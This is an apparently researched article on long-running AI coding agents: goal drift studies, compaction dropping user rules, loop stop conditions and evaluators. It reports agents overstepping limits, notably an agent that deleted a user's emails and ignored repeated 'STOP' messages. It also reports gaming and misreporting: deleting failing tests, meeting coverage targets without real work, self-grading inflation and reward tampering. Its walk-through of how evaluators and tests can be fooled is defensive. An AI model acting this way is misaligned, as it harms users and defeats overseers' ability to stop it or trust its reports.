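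The Office tested the point with a detailed prompt for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system followed some of the instructions but not others. It also filled in the cat's breed and pose, which the prompt didn't mention, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

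In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times doesn't help establish authorship, because each attempt only "re-rolls" the dice, and choosing the best result doesn't help either. The Office relied on earlier cases about people who hire others to produce a work. In one, a man who gave a printer detailed directions for a set of maps was the author, because the printer's contribution was mechanical. In another, an organisation that commissioned a sculpture couldn't claim authorship just because it had given the artist detailed suggestions.

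The finding counts against the comparison with a compiler, since the Office doesn't think current AI systems carry out instructions mechanically. The Office considers the user's lack of control "even clearer" when a system rewrites prompts internally, and thinks more automated prompt-writing could reduce control further. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag had argued in their comments that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. The Office accepts that better tools may change its conclusion.

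But authorship is a different question from safety. Authorship in copyright law depends on who determined the expression in a work, such as the words of a story or the composition of a picture. Safety depends on whether someone can foresee and prevent the harm a system might do. Who chose the cat's breed matters for authorship but not for safety. A programmer who writes a computer worm by hand is the author of every line but may be unable to stop it once it spreads.

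The Office's reasoning treats authorship and oversight as separate. It observes that someone who commissions a human artist can "oversee, direct, and understand" the artist's contributions, even though the artist may be the sole author. A developer could be in the same position with a coding agent. If the agent writes all the code in an isolated copy of the project, the developer may have no copyright in it but can still read it and reject the change to the receipt email before that change reaches customers.

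## Does the first instruction keep its hold over a long run?

Even if a first prompt authorises everything that follows, the agent's behaviour may gradually depart from the objective in that prompt. Researchers call this goal drift.

A first instruction can lose force in several ways. It becomes a small part of a long history, such as a thirty-word goal followed by 100,000 tokens of code, test results and remarks. The agent may come across competing aims, such as a code comment in which someone recommends what the user ruled out. It may also follow its own earlier choices instead of the instruction, because a language model tends to continue the patterns in its input. When the history is compacted into a summary, the summary may omit the instruction. In experiments since 2025, newer models have become much better at resisting competing aims, but they still lose instructions in compaction.

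### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made a model the portfolio manager of a fictional firm and gave it tools to buy and sell shares. A standing instruction set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News stories about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors then pushed the agent towards the opposing goal of maximising profit. None of these messages contained a direct order to change its goal.

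The researchers compared how much of its budget the agent invested in suitable shares with and without this pressure:

```
drift = share without pressure - share under pressure
        (or 0 if the result is negative)
```

An agent that invested 80 per cent of its budget in suitable shares when left alone, and 60 per cent under pressure, would score 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 variations of each setting. After 30 simulated quarters, agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The prompt in those runs only stated the goal. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt also called it the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other one.

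In a harder version, the agent first pursued the opposite goal as a temporary means to the real one. Drift increased with the length of this phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even when the phase exceeded 90,000 tokens. At worst, it was slightly slow to sell shares that no longer suited the goal.

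To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the instruction explained little of it. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies, apparently because the models copied the meaningless pattern. They treat this as suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. If they are right, an agent's own past behaviour weakens the first instruction more than the amount of text added since.

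### Newer models and inherited histories

The basic result no longer holds for several newer models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. None of these models drifted over 30 steps of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers gave each one the history of a 30-step run by GPT-4o mini and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a longer test, where GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1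 recovered consistently. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

The original instruction was in the prompt throughout, and many of these models restated the goal correctly, but they didn't undo what the previous agent had done. Similar situations arise in loops whenever one agent continues another's work, though few agents will inherit a history as one-sided as this one.

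A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers edited its standing instructions, without announcing the change, to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. This is a good reason for Codex to announce a mid-run change of goal in a new message.

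Some of the apparent drift was confusion about the instruction. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including shares already in the portfolio, had to serve the goal. How a model ranked instructions by source poorly predicted how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B obeyed its standing instructions over a contradictory user message more often than most of the models, yet it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user but resisted drift better.

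The researchers ran only ten variations of each trading test. In a second simulation, where the agent had to rank emergency patients by insurance instead of medical need, most models recovered from an inherited history. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so it is unknown whether the leading models of autumn 2026 inherit drift in this way.

Coding agents can also drift towards what they were trained to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that they readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but kept to instructions that protected either, even under pressure to break them. It also found that violations tended to increase over a run, especially when the code contained comments arguing for them. A user might welcome an agent that insists on security, but the agent would still be overriding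 their instruction.

### Long runs that stayed on the goal

The best evidence that current agents can keep to a goal comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 108 tasks that each involved building a three-dimensional browser game from an empty folder. A typical build took several hours and around a thousand calls to the model, and the harness compacted the history several times.

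The researchers divided each run into quarters, sampled operations from each quarter, and had a language model judge whether every sampled operation still served the task. The answer was yes 100 per cent of the time for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5 per cent, and reached 96.2 per cent by the last.

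Most of the violations were of instructions about how to work. For example, the agent started to code when told only to plan. Without these violations, Kimi K3's figure rises to 99.3 per cent.

Building a game is an easy goal for an agent to remember, because the half-built game is in the folder and the task gives it no reason to build something else. The judge was also a model, and it saw only a sample of the operations. Even so, these runs were far longer than the trading simulations and used much newer models, so they are a better guide to how a current coding agent behaves when it has a clear thing to build.

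An agent can keep to its goal and still fail to reach it. The best configuration earned only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified. In July, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reported that the strongest of 17 models passed 28.3 per cent of its long command-line tasks. Many agents ran out of time after making partial progress, and others stopped early without checking their work properly, both of which can happen when an agent still remembers its task.

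Researchers also have trouble separating drift from sensible changes of plan. In the last quarter of the largest game builds, 91.4 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations followed its original plan, and all of them served the goal. Most of the departures came from approved changes of scope. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that evaluators have no agreed test for goal drift, and that telling it apart from acceptable adaptation is an unsolved problem. A test that counted every departure from the first plan as drift would give good scores to agents that do their job worse because they never adapt.

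### What a summary keeps

In compaction, the working model usually writes the summary that replaces its own history, so it decides which of the user's instructions it can read later.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures what these summaries leave out. One of its tests, ProgramBench, gives an agent a working program without its source code and has it write a new version that behaves the same way. The user's first message tells the agent not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. After compaction, the agent can see those rules only if its summary repeats them.

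On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. Omissions increased because each summary drew on the one before and nothing put a missing rule back, even though the harness included an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

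Some agents broke the rules, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking the rules might instead have led agents to omit them, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

A good final result can hide the loss of the original rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well on the tasks when the harness compacted their context at 160,000 tokens as when it did so at 380,000. They could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, but those files didn't contain the rules.

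The same pattern appears in real work. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded sessions with coding agents and identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost only 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone, such as an instruction not to touch the payments folder.

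*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows that a missing rule changes what an agent does. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was visible, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of runs. The rate was 0 for GLM-5.1, 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These rates are probably higher than a typical product would produce, because Chen forced the compaction summaries to be very short.

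In 81 runs that Chen checked with several judges, the agent never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but it broke 40 per cent of the rules that the summary had left out. Length alone did not cause the violations, at least for GLM-5.1, which obeyed the rule throughout a long, uncompacted history.

Which model wrote the summary also mattered. Agents running on three different models broke the rule 7 to 13 per cent of the time when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, but GLM-5.1 broke it 53 per cent of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summary. Summaries from a cheaper model can also make agents do worse at the task itself. When Salle and colleagues had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries in a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, although Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed.

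Rules in the system message, which many harnesses leave out of compaction, were safe in Chen's tests, but when the same rules came from the user, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points. Compaction also weakened rules specific to an organisation far more than it weakened norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The user's own preferences are therefore most at risk, because the model has no other source for them.

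### The OpenClaw inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails without permission. She had asked it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". In an explanation quoted by Willison, she said the method had worked on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction.

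At 6 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued and wrote itself the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman (2026) reports that she had tested the agent for weeks beforehand and called the incident a "rookie mistake". Goldman also reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

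Yue herself blamed compaction for the deletions, but she had some doubts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested the agent had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new. The harness may not have delivered them to the model until the current work finished, but that is a guess.

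In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation to test whether her explanation was plausible. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and a similar instruction, let the history grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it, and sent a message such as "continue". The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

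The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained. So Yue's explanation is plausible, though an experiment on a different model can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, unapproved deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A repeated instruction to wait then conflicts with a summary that describes the task as deletion.

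Yue sensibly tested the agent on a small inbox before the February run, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test couldn't reveal this fault. Someone who tries out a loop for ten turns before leaving it to run overnight could make the same mistake.

### Codex goals after compaction

Codex should be less vulnerable because it stores the goal separately, but some users have reported trouble. *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a `/goal` run's state as fragile after compaction when the work depends on remembering results the agent has already validated. In another post, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complains that the agent then enters endless rounds of tests and subagents.

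These are individual complaints, and two different faults could produce them. The harness might fail to send the continuation prompt after compacting, so the goal would still be in storage but not in the model's context. Or the harness might send the prompt correctly alongside a summary that had lost the test results, so the model would have the goal but not its progress towards it. In either case, the user would see the agent repeating the same work. Only a record of the exact text sent to the model would show which fault had occurred.

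The user who complained about the lost acceptance goal suggested a fixed record that would survive every compaction. It would contain the outcome and the required tests, with each marked as passed, failed or not yet run. The user also asked for a visible count of compactions and a list of the constraints that each one had kept, which could help users notice a missing instruction before the agent acted without it.

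### One mistake in a thousand steps

A common argument for expecting long runs to go wrong is arithmetical. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, gives the textbook version, in which each step has the same small chance of error and errors are independent. If each step stays faithful to the instruction with probability p, the chance that all n steps do is pⁿ. With p at 0.999 and 1,000 steps:

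```
0.999^1000 = 0.368, or about 37%
```

| Chance that each step is faithful | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | Below 0.01% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | Below 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula correctly gives how reliable each step would need to be if nothing corrected mistakes. An agent that departs from its instructions once in a thousand steps seems very reliable, but nearly two-thirds of its thousand-step runs would contain at least one departure.

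Real errors aren't independent, though. Suppose an agent misunderstands the goal in one run out of ten and gets 1 per cent of the steps in that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. The average error rate is still one step in a thousand, yet about 90 per cent of runs are completely faithful instead of 37 per cent. The remaining runs contain all the errors, about ten each. Compaction also clusters errors, because once a rule is missing, every later step it should have governed is at risk.

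Agents can also recover. If an agent leaves the goal with probability e at each step, and returns with probability r at each step once it has left, then in the long run the share of steps that it spends on the goal is:

```
share on goal = r / (r + e)
```

Over a long run, the agent's chance of returning to the goal at each step (r) can matter as much as its chance of leaving it (e). If e is 0.001 and r is 0.1, the agent is on the goal 99 per cent of the time, and an average detour lasts ten steps. With e unchanged and r at 0.001, the share drops to 50 per cent. If r is zero, an agent that leaves the goal never comes back, as the simple formula assumes.

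In Kimi K3's game builds, the agent was more faithful to the first instruction at the end than at the beginning, so an instruction's hold doesn't always weaken over a run. A failed test, a second look at the specification or a message from the user can bring an agent back to it. But a test detects only the faults it covers, and an agent can satisfy a condition without serving the condition's purpose. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that verification may find a departure only after the agent has spent a lot of effort on it, and that drift is hard to catch early because it builds up from steps that each look plausible.

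The agent also has to recover before it does permanent harm. A coding agent that strays from its instruction for ten steps in a copy of a project wastes some time. Even if Yue's agent had returned to her instruction after ten steps, the emails would still have been gone.

### Restating the goal or starting afresh

Repeating the goal at every turn, as Codex does, repairs different faults from starting a fresh session each time, as a Ralph loop does:

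| Fault | Repeating the goal each turn | Starting a fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| A summary has lost the goal | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| A summary has lost a rule that isn't in the goal | No | Only if the rule is in the prompt or a file |
| The history is full of bad precedents | Helps some models | Removes the history, but not the files |
| An earlier session wrote a mistake into the plan or the code | No | No |
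| The goal was wrong or vague from the start | No | No |

Repeating the rules works well when a summary has simply left them out. Chen had the harness exempt the rules from compaction and insert them again, word for word, after each summary. This cut violations to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious, as they still completed 99 per cent of the permitted actions in a separate test.

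But a continuation prompt doesn't protect a rule that the user mentions only in a later message. Timing can also be a problem, because the prompt arrives between turns, and the harness may compact the history in the middle of a turn with hundreds of tool calls. Anyone who wants a rule to last should therefore put it in the goal or in a file the agent reads every time.

Repeating the instruction is less effective when earlier actions have set a bad precedent. The models that inherited GPT-4o mini's drift did so even though the correct goal was in their context at every step. A fresh session would have removed the misleading history, but the unsuitable shares would still have been in the portfolio. In a coding loop, the plan, notes and code likewise persist between sessions, which is how Huntley's faulty specification could mislead one new session after another for a month.

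A fresh session also discards good information. If the user corrected the agent in conversation and nobody recorded the correction, the next session won't have it. Saving the whole history to a file would preserve the correction, but doing so didn't raise scores in the tests by Salle and colleagues, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it at reproducing research papers. An agent has no particular reason to search for a rule it doesn't know is missing.

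Wang and colleagues tried keeping the rules in a separate list. A small model read each of the user's messages and copied any lasting constraint into the list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured more than 90 per cent of the constraints, whereas the summaries they tested had kept an average of 17 per cent. On two-choice questions, agents chose the answer that obeyed the constraint 93 to 96 per cent of the time with the list and about 54 per cent without it, which is close to chance.

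This method depends on knowing which messages came from the user. If a loop labels an evaluator's comments as user messages, the small model could add one to the list, and the harness would then repeat it after every compaction as though the user had typed it.

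## Who decides when the loop stops?

A loop doesn't wait for the user after each turn, so the user's next natural chance to look at the work comes when the loop stops. If it stops too early, the user may accept unfinished work as finished. A loop that runs too long spends more money and makes more changes than the user wanted, leaving more to check.

Most loops divide the decision among several of these deciders:

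| Decider | Basis for stopping | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The working model | Its own view of the work | It reports success too early |
| A second model | Whatever it can read of the run | It accepts a false or incomplete report |
| A test or script | A result that a program can compute | It passes work that misses the purpose |
| A budget | Turns, tokens or money spent | It ends the run at an arbitrary point |
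| A clock | Time elapsed | It ends the run at an arbitrary point |
| The user | Whatever they have looked at | They aren't watching |

### The working model's word

Codex lets the working model decide when a goal is complete. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition, so users should think of a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor". OpenAI's longer guide is stricter. It says Codex should mark a goal complete only after checking the objective against tests, logs, files or other evidence, not because the model believes it is probably done.

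The two statements agree only if the model's confidence follows the evidence. Codex's continuation prompt requires an audit, but the model that did the work also performs it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) cites research in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. A failed test gives the model that kind of feedback.

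Another coding agent, CodeWhale, relies on the working model even more. Its developers set no limit on the number of continuations because they think a goal should run "until done," not "until N turns". The run ends when the model reports that the goal is complete or blocked, the user pauses or clears it, or an optional budget runs out. If the user sets no budget and is away, only the model can end the run.

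According to a copy of Codex's tool instructions on the Chinese developer site CSDN, the model can't mark a goal complete merely because the budget is nearly exhausted or because it is stopping work. It also can't report that it is blocked just because the task is hard, slow or uncertain, or because it "would benefit from clarification". These rules prevent the agent from giving up early, but they also discourage it from stopping when it isn't sure what the user wants.

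The agent can still ask a question in its closing message. If an automatic turn contains no tool call, Codex suppresses the next automatic turn, so the loop would halt if the agent only asked a question. But if the agent edited a file and then asked, it would normally receive another continuation prompt instead of an answer.

### Claude Code's evaluator

In Claude Code, the evaluator decides whether the goal is complete. Two of its three verdicts end the loop and clear the goal: "met", which Claude Code records as achieved, and "impossible", which it records as failed. So the evaluator can also abandon a goal on the user's behalf, and a user who disagrees has to set the goal again.

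The evaluator reads only the transcript and runs nothing. It has good evidence if Claude runs the tests and their output appears in the conversation, but if Claude only writes that the tests pass, the evaluator has to decide whether to believe it. A passing result can also be out of date, since an agent might run the tests and then break something while tidying the code. Anthropic therefore advises users to write a condition that Claude's output can demonstrate, and to name the check, such as a test command that must finish without an error.

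In *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026), Google engineer Osmani warns readers not to mistake this evaluator for a reviewer. It checks whether the transcript meets the user's stated rules, not whether the work is good. He describes an agent that accepted a page's speed after measuring it on a desktop computer, when the user cared about phones. An independent reviewer might notice the mismatch, but the evaluator would have no rule to apply unless the condition mentioned phones.

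Even a turn limit depends on the evaluator's judgement. If a user adds "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, Claude reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether Claude has reached it. The added clause doesn't set a counter in the harness, which keeps its own count of evaluated turns for the status view and resets it when the user resumes a saved session. A wrong count in the conversation could therefore end the run early or let it continue past 20 turns.

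Ordinary code stops the loop after several turns in a row without a tool call. The harness prints a warning and returns control to the user. The goal stays set, and evaluation resumes after the user's next prompt. This rule catches two models that are only talking to each other, but not an agent that runs the same failing test every turn, because each run counts as a tool call.

If an agent tries the same command a third time and the result hasn't changed, Osmani thinks it is probably time to stop. In his sample goal for speeding up a dashboard, every turn must improve at least one reported measurement. The agent must abort after two consecutive turns without improvement, and it must stop after ten turns regardless.

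### Three idle check-ins

Claude Code has another limit for goals that are waiting on background work, such as a long test. The harness sends Claude its first check-in on that work after half an hour, starting a turn to deliver it if the session is idle. By default, the second check-in comes an hour after the first and the third two hours after that, about three and a half hours into the wait.

Anthropic limits these idle check-ins to three per goal between the user's prompts. The third includes a notice that there will be no more until the user sends another message. The company introduced idle check-ins in version 2.1.236 but didn't cap them until version 2.1.246. Before the cap, the harness could keep starting these turns for as long as the goal was waiting, even if the user never came back.

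The cap applies only while background work is delaying a goal in an interactive session, so it isn't a general limit on how long Claude can work without a person. When the background task finishes, its result starts a new turn anyway, and a goal with no background work can run for many more than three turns without a human prompt.

Errors can also stop a run. Claude Code clears the goal if the credit balance runs out, the model is unavailable, or compaction can't shorten the history enough. After a dropped connection or an overloaded server, recent versions retry up to three times before pausing. A usage limit also pauses the goal. If the session is set to continue when the limit resets, this pause protects the provider's capacity, but Claude resumes work without asking the user.

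### Codex's queue and budget

Codex gives the user priority over the loop. It doesn't start an automatic turn while a message from the user is waiting, and it pauses the goal if the user interrupts a turn. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* uses "steering" to mean adding an instruction while Codex is working, and one of its examples is "Show me the preview link before anything is posted". That message could prevent a mistake only if someone is there to send it.

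Codex is stricter than Claude Code about inactivity, because it suppresses the next automatic turn after just one without a tool call. But it has much the same weakness, since a useless tool call still counts as activity.

Shi uses the source code to explain how a Codex token budget works. At the start of a turn, the harness records how many tokens the thread has used. After each tool call, it adds the difference to the goal's running total. When the total reaches the limit, the harness inserts an instruction to start no new substantive work and to summarise what the model tried, the evidence, any blockers and the best next step. For example, if the goal is to reduce a checkout's response time from 180 to 120 milliseconds and the agent has reached 130 when the token budget runs out, the goal's status becomes "budget-limited" instead of "complete".

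The label a harness gives an ended run matters to a user who was asleep while it ran. A harness that marked every ended run as done would hide the cases where the agent missed its target. One entry in the Loop Library, Forward Future's public catalogue of loop designs, has a rule that running out of budget never counts as success.

A budget can also warn the model before it runs out. In *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, Vaughan describes a setting added to Codex in June 2026 that reminds the agent how many tokens remain each time it uses another tenth of its budget. When the budget runs out, Codex saves the goal's state and pauses. Users have reason to want such a setting. Vaughan cites one who complained that a single 12-hour goal had used over 70 per cent of a week's allowance on OpenAI's Pro plan.

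### Letting a program refuse

Hermes Agent's judge receives less information than Claude Code's evaluator. It gets the goal, roughly the last four kilobytes of the agent's closing message, and some details about running background processes. By default, the same model does the work and judges it. If the judge fails or returns a malformed answer, Hermes continues the run, and a default budget of 20 automatic turns eventually pauses it.

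Nous Research acknowledges that the judge sometimes keeps the loop running after a goal is finished and sometimes declares an unfinished goal done. In the first case, the turn budget eventually stops the loop. In the second, the user has to notice the mistake. The company designed the judge to be conservative about declaring goals done so that the second mistake is rarer.

Users can add what Nous Research calls a quality gate, a command that must succeed before the goal can count as done. The harness runs the command after each turn. If it fails, the harness skips the judge and sends the end of the error output back to the agent as its next prompt. After three retries by default, Hermes pauses for a person. If the command succeeds, the judge still has to decide whether the goal is complete.

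A Claude Code stop hook can run a script in the same way. The script's result doesn't depend on how confidently the agent reports its work, which is an advantage over having a model judge the report. But an agent that can edit the tests can change what the script measures.

### Fifty published loops

Macedo sorts checks into a five-level ladder and used it to classify all 50 designs in the Loop Library by hand:

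| Level | Kind of check | Example | Loops that mainly use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic | A program's exit code, which reports success or failure | 25 |
| 2 | A rule applied to the text | A style checker | 10 |
| 3 | Delayed results from real use | A deployment or a customer's response | 3 |
| 4 | A model's judgement | A score against written criteria | 11 |
| 5 | A person's judgement | Approval at a checkpoint | 1 |

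Macedo calls the first two levels the autonomous zone because their checks can run immediately with nobody present. Of the 50 loops, 70 per cent relied mainly on these checks, and 74 per cent named distinct end states, such as success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted. Only one loop used a person as its main check, but 36 per cent included human approval somewhere, mostly before destructive, financial or public actions.

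Macedo warns designers not to pretend that a level 4 check is a level 1 check, which can easily happen with a Claude Code goal. The exit code of a test command is a level 1 check. But when the evaluator reads that code in a transcript and decides whether the condition holds, the decision to stop the loop is a model's judgement, which is level 4.

The percentages also depend on one person's reading of the designs. Macedo puts exit codes at level 1 but lists tests among the examples for level 3, so another person could reasonably place the same test suite at either level. Macedo accepts that others might classify some loops differently, that the catalogue isn't a random sample, and that some entries required guesswork.

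More importantly, Macedo didn't run any of the loops, so the corpus can't show how often they stop correctly, or whether loops with better checks produce better work. A design can define a "stalled" state that the agent never detects, and a deterministic check can still test the wrong thing.

*Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a catalogue can't show how many projects run such loops. The team searched 36,710 code repositories and, after removing duplicates and dead links, confirmed that autonomous agent loops had run in 217, or about 0.6 per cent. In 12 of those, somebody had manually switched off every trigger the researchers found.

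Of the 256 repositories inspected closely, 55 (about 21 per cent) had a goal or stop condition, 101 had a spending or turn limit and 76 had a separate verifier. By comparison, 66 per cent of the Loop Library's designs set a verifiable goal, but the two studies measured different things. Most of the confirmed loops reviewed proposed code changes, which may need no stop condition beyond finishing the review. Goals that developers type on their own computers usually leave no trace in a repository. Claude Code also made these annotations, so they carry some of the uncertainty of any model's judgement.

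The researchers also found that GitHub had marked some runs as successful even though the agent had never started, because the surrounding script had finished without an error. One project's loop for sorting bug reports had logged 6,290 runs, and the agent hadn't started in any of the runs they checked. Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence in practitioners' writing for the claimed benefits of loops, and they plan an experiment that compares runs with and without an explicit goal.

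### Conditions met in letter only

A completion condition is a proxy for what the user wants. Passing tests are a proxy for working software, and a high coverage figure is a proxy for a thorough search. An agent can meet the condition without achieving what the user wants, for example by deleting a failing test.

Trail of Bits ran into this problem while using Codex goals to look for security bugs in widely used open-source software, a project it runs with OpenAI. Its engineers noticed that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when explicitly asked to read everything. They built a tool called aicov that records which lines Codex has opened, so they no longer had to rely on its own account of what it had read.

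When Trail of Bits engineers put coverage into the same goal as finding bugs, Codex concentrated on coverage and became worse at finding bugs. It could also meet a target for lines read without thinking about any of them. The engineers had more success when they removed coverage from the goal. Codex first surveyed the code and picked the five most promising areas to attack. The engineers then gave each area its own session and added an open-ended session for the code the others didn't cover.

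Before each run, the company now has Codex list shortcuts a model could take to satisfy the goal, then revise the wording. Its engineers add exclusions as they discover new shortcuts. This is useful, but it depends on somebody noticing each shortcut, and one that leaves no obvious sign could survive many revisions.

Trail of Bits also instructs Codex not to accept "no bugs found" as a finished result. For heavily audited code, this stops the agent from giving up after a superficial search. But if the code contains no bug of the kind requested, the run can end only when the agent gets stuck, reaches a limit or produces a false finding. To guard against false findings, the company's pipeline for the Rust programming language requires two model judges to accept each finding before it reaches a person. The second judge is a different model that looks for a working demonstration. Every Rust bug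 submitted in the project came through this pipeline, but the company doesn't report how many false findings each judge removed.

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the studies Macedo reviews, a model that graded its own work in a shared context gave itself rising scores while the real quality stalled or fell. Models trained on easy ways to cheat sometimes went on to edit their own reward signal. Other models tampered with their environment instead of solving the task, and instructions not to do so reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. Surveys have also found that model judges are biased and sensitive to the wording of their prompts.

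Most of this work predates goal commands and concerns training or the agent's inner cycle. Macedo describes applying it to outer loops as an argued analogy. The research is good evidence that these failures happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen in a typical goal run in 2026.

Macedo's remedy for self-grading, which is to separate the context as well as the roles, suggests a weakness in Claude Code's arrangement. Claude Code's evaluator is a fresh model, but it reads the conversation in which the working model has explained why its work is finished. Vaughan recommends a verifier that never sees the working agent's reasoning and can read the code but not change it. Such a verifier would have to assess the code independently, which would take more time and tokens.

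### A weak condition made stronger

Suppose customers can't sign in to a shop, and 3 of the 42 tests for the sign-in code fail. The shop's developer types a condition that Anthropic uses as an example of one the evaluator can judge:

```
/goal All tests in test/auth pass
```

The evaluator can read a test result, but this wording would let the agent delete the three failing tests. Anthropic recommends adding constraints such as "no other test file is modified". That would protect tests elsewhere in the project, but the agent might still be able to change the ones in this folder.

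A stronger version could look like this, where `start` is a label that the developer attached to the code before the run:

```
/goal Fix the fault that stops customers signing in.
Done when, after the last edit, `npm test -- test/auth`
exits 0 and reports 42 tests run, none skipped.
`git diff start -- test package.json` must print nothing.
Show the output of both commands in the final turn.
Stop and report if a test itself seems wrong, if the fix
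needs a database change, or if two turns in a row
repair no further test.
```

The second command lists changes to the existing tests and to the file that defines the test command. The new wording closes most of the easy routes, but not all of them:

| Shortcut | First condition | Stronger condition |
|---|---|---|
| Report a pass without running the tests | The evaluator might accept it | The output has to be in the transcript |
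| Delete or skip the failing tests | Allowed | Ruled out by the count and the list of changes |
| Make a test less demanding | Allowed | Ruled out by the list of changes |
| Edit the code after the tests pass | The evaluator might miss it | The tests have to run again |
| Always let the test account in | Allowed | Still passes |
| Make sign-in take 30 seconds | Allowed | Still passes, unless a test has a time limit |

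The fifth shortcut would satisfy every line of the condition but create a security hole. The developer could catch it by keeping a few extra tests hidden from the agent and running them before accepting the result. They could also read the changes to the sign-in code, which might take only a few minutes for a small repair.

The developer could also move both commands into a stop hook or a quality gate, so that a program checks the results instead of a model reading about them. The script should be stored where the agent can't edit it. The developer would still need to choose the right tests, since a script enforces a bad condition as reliably as a good one.

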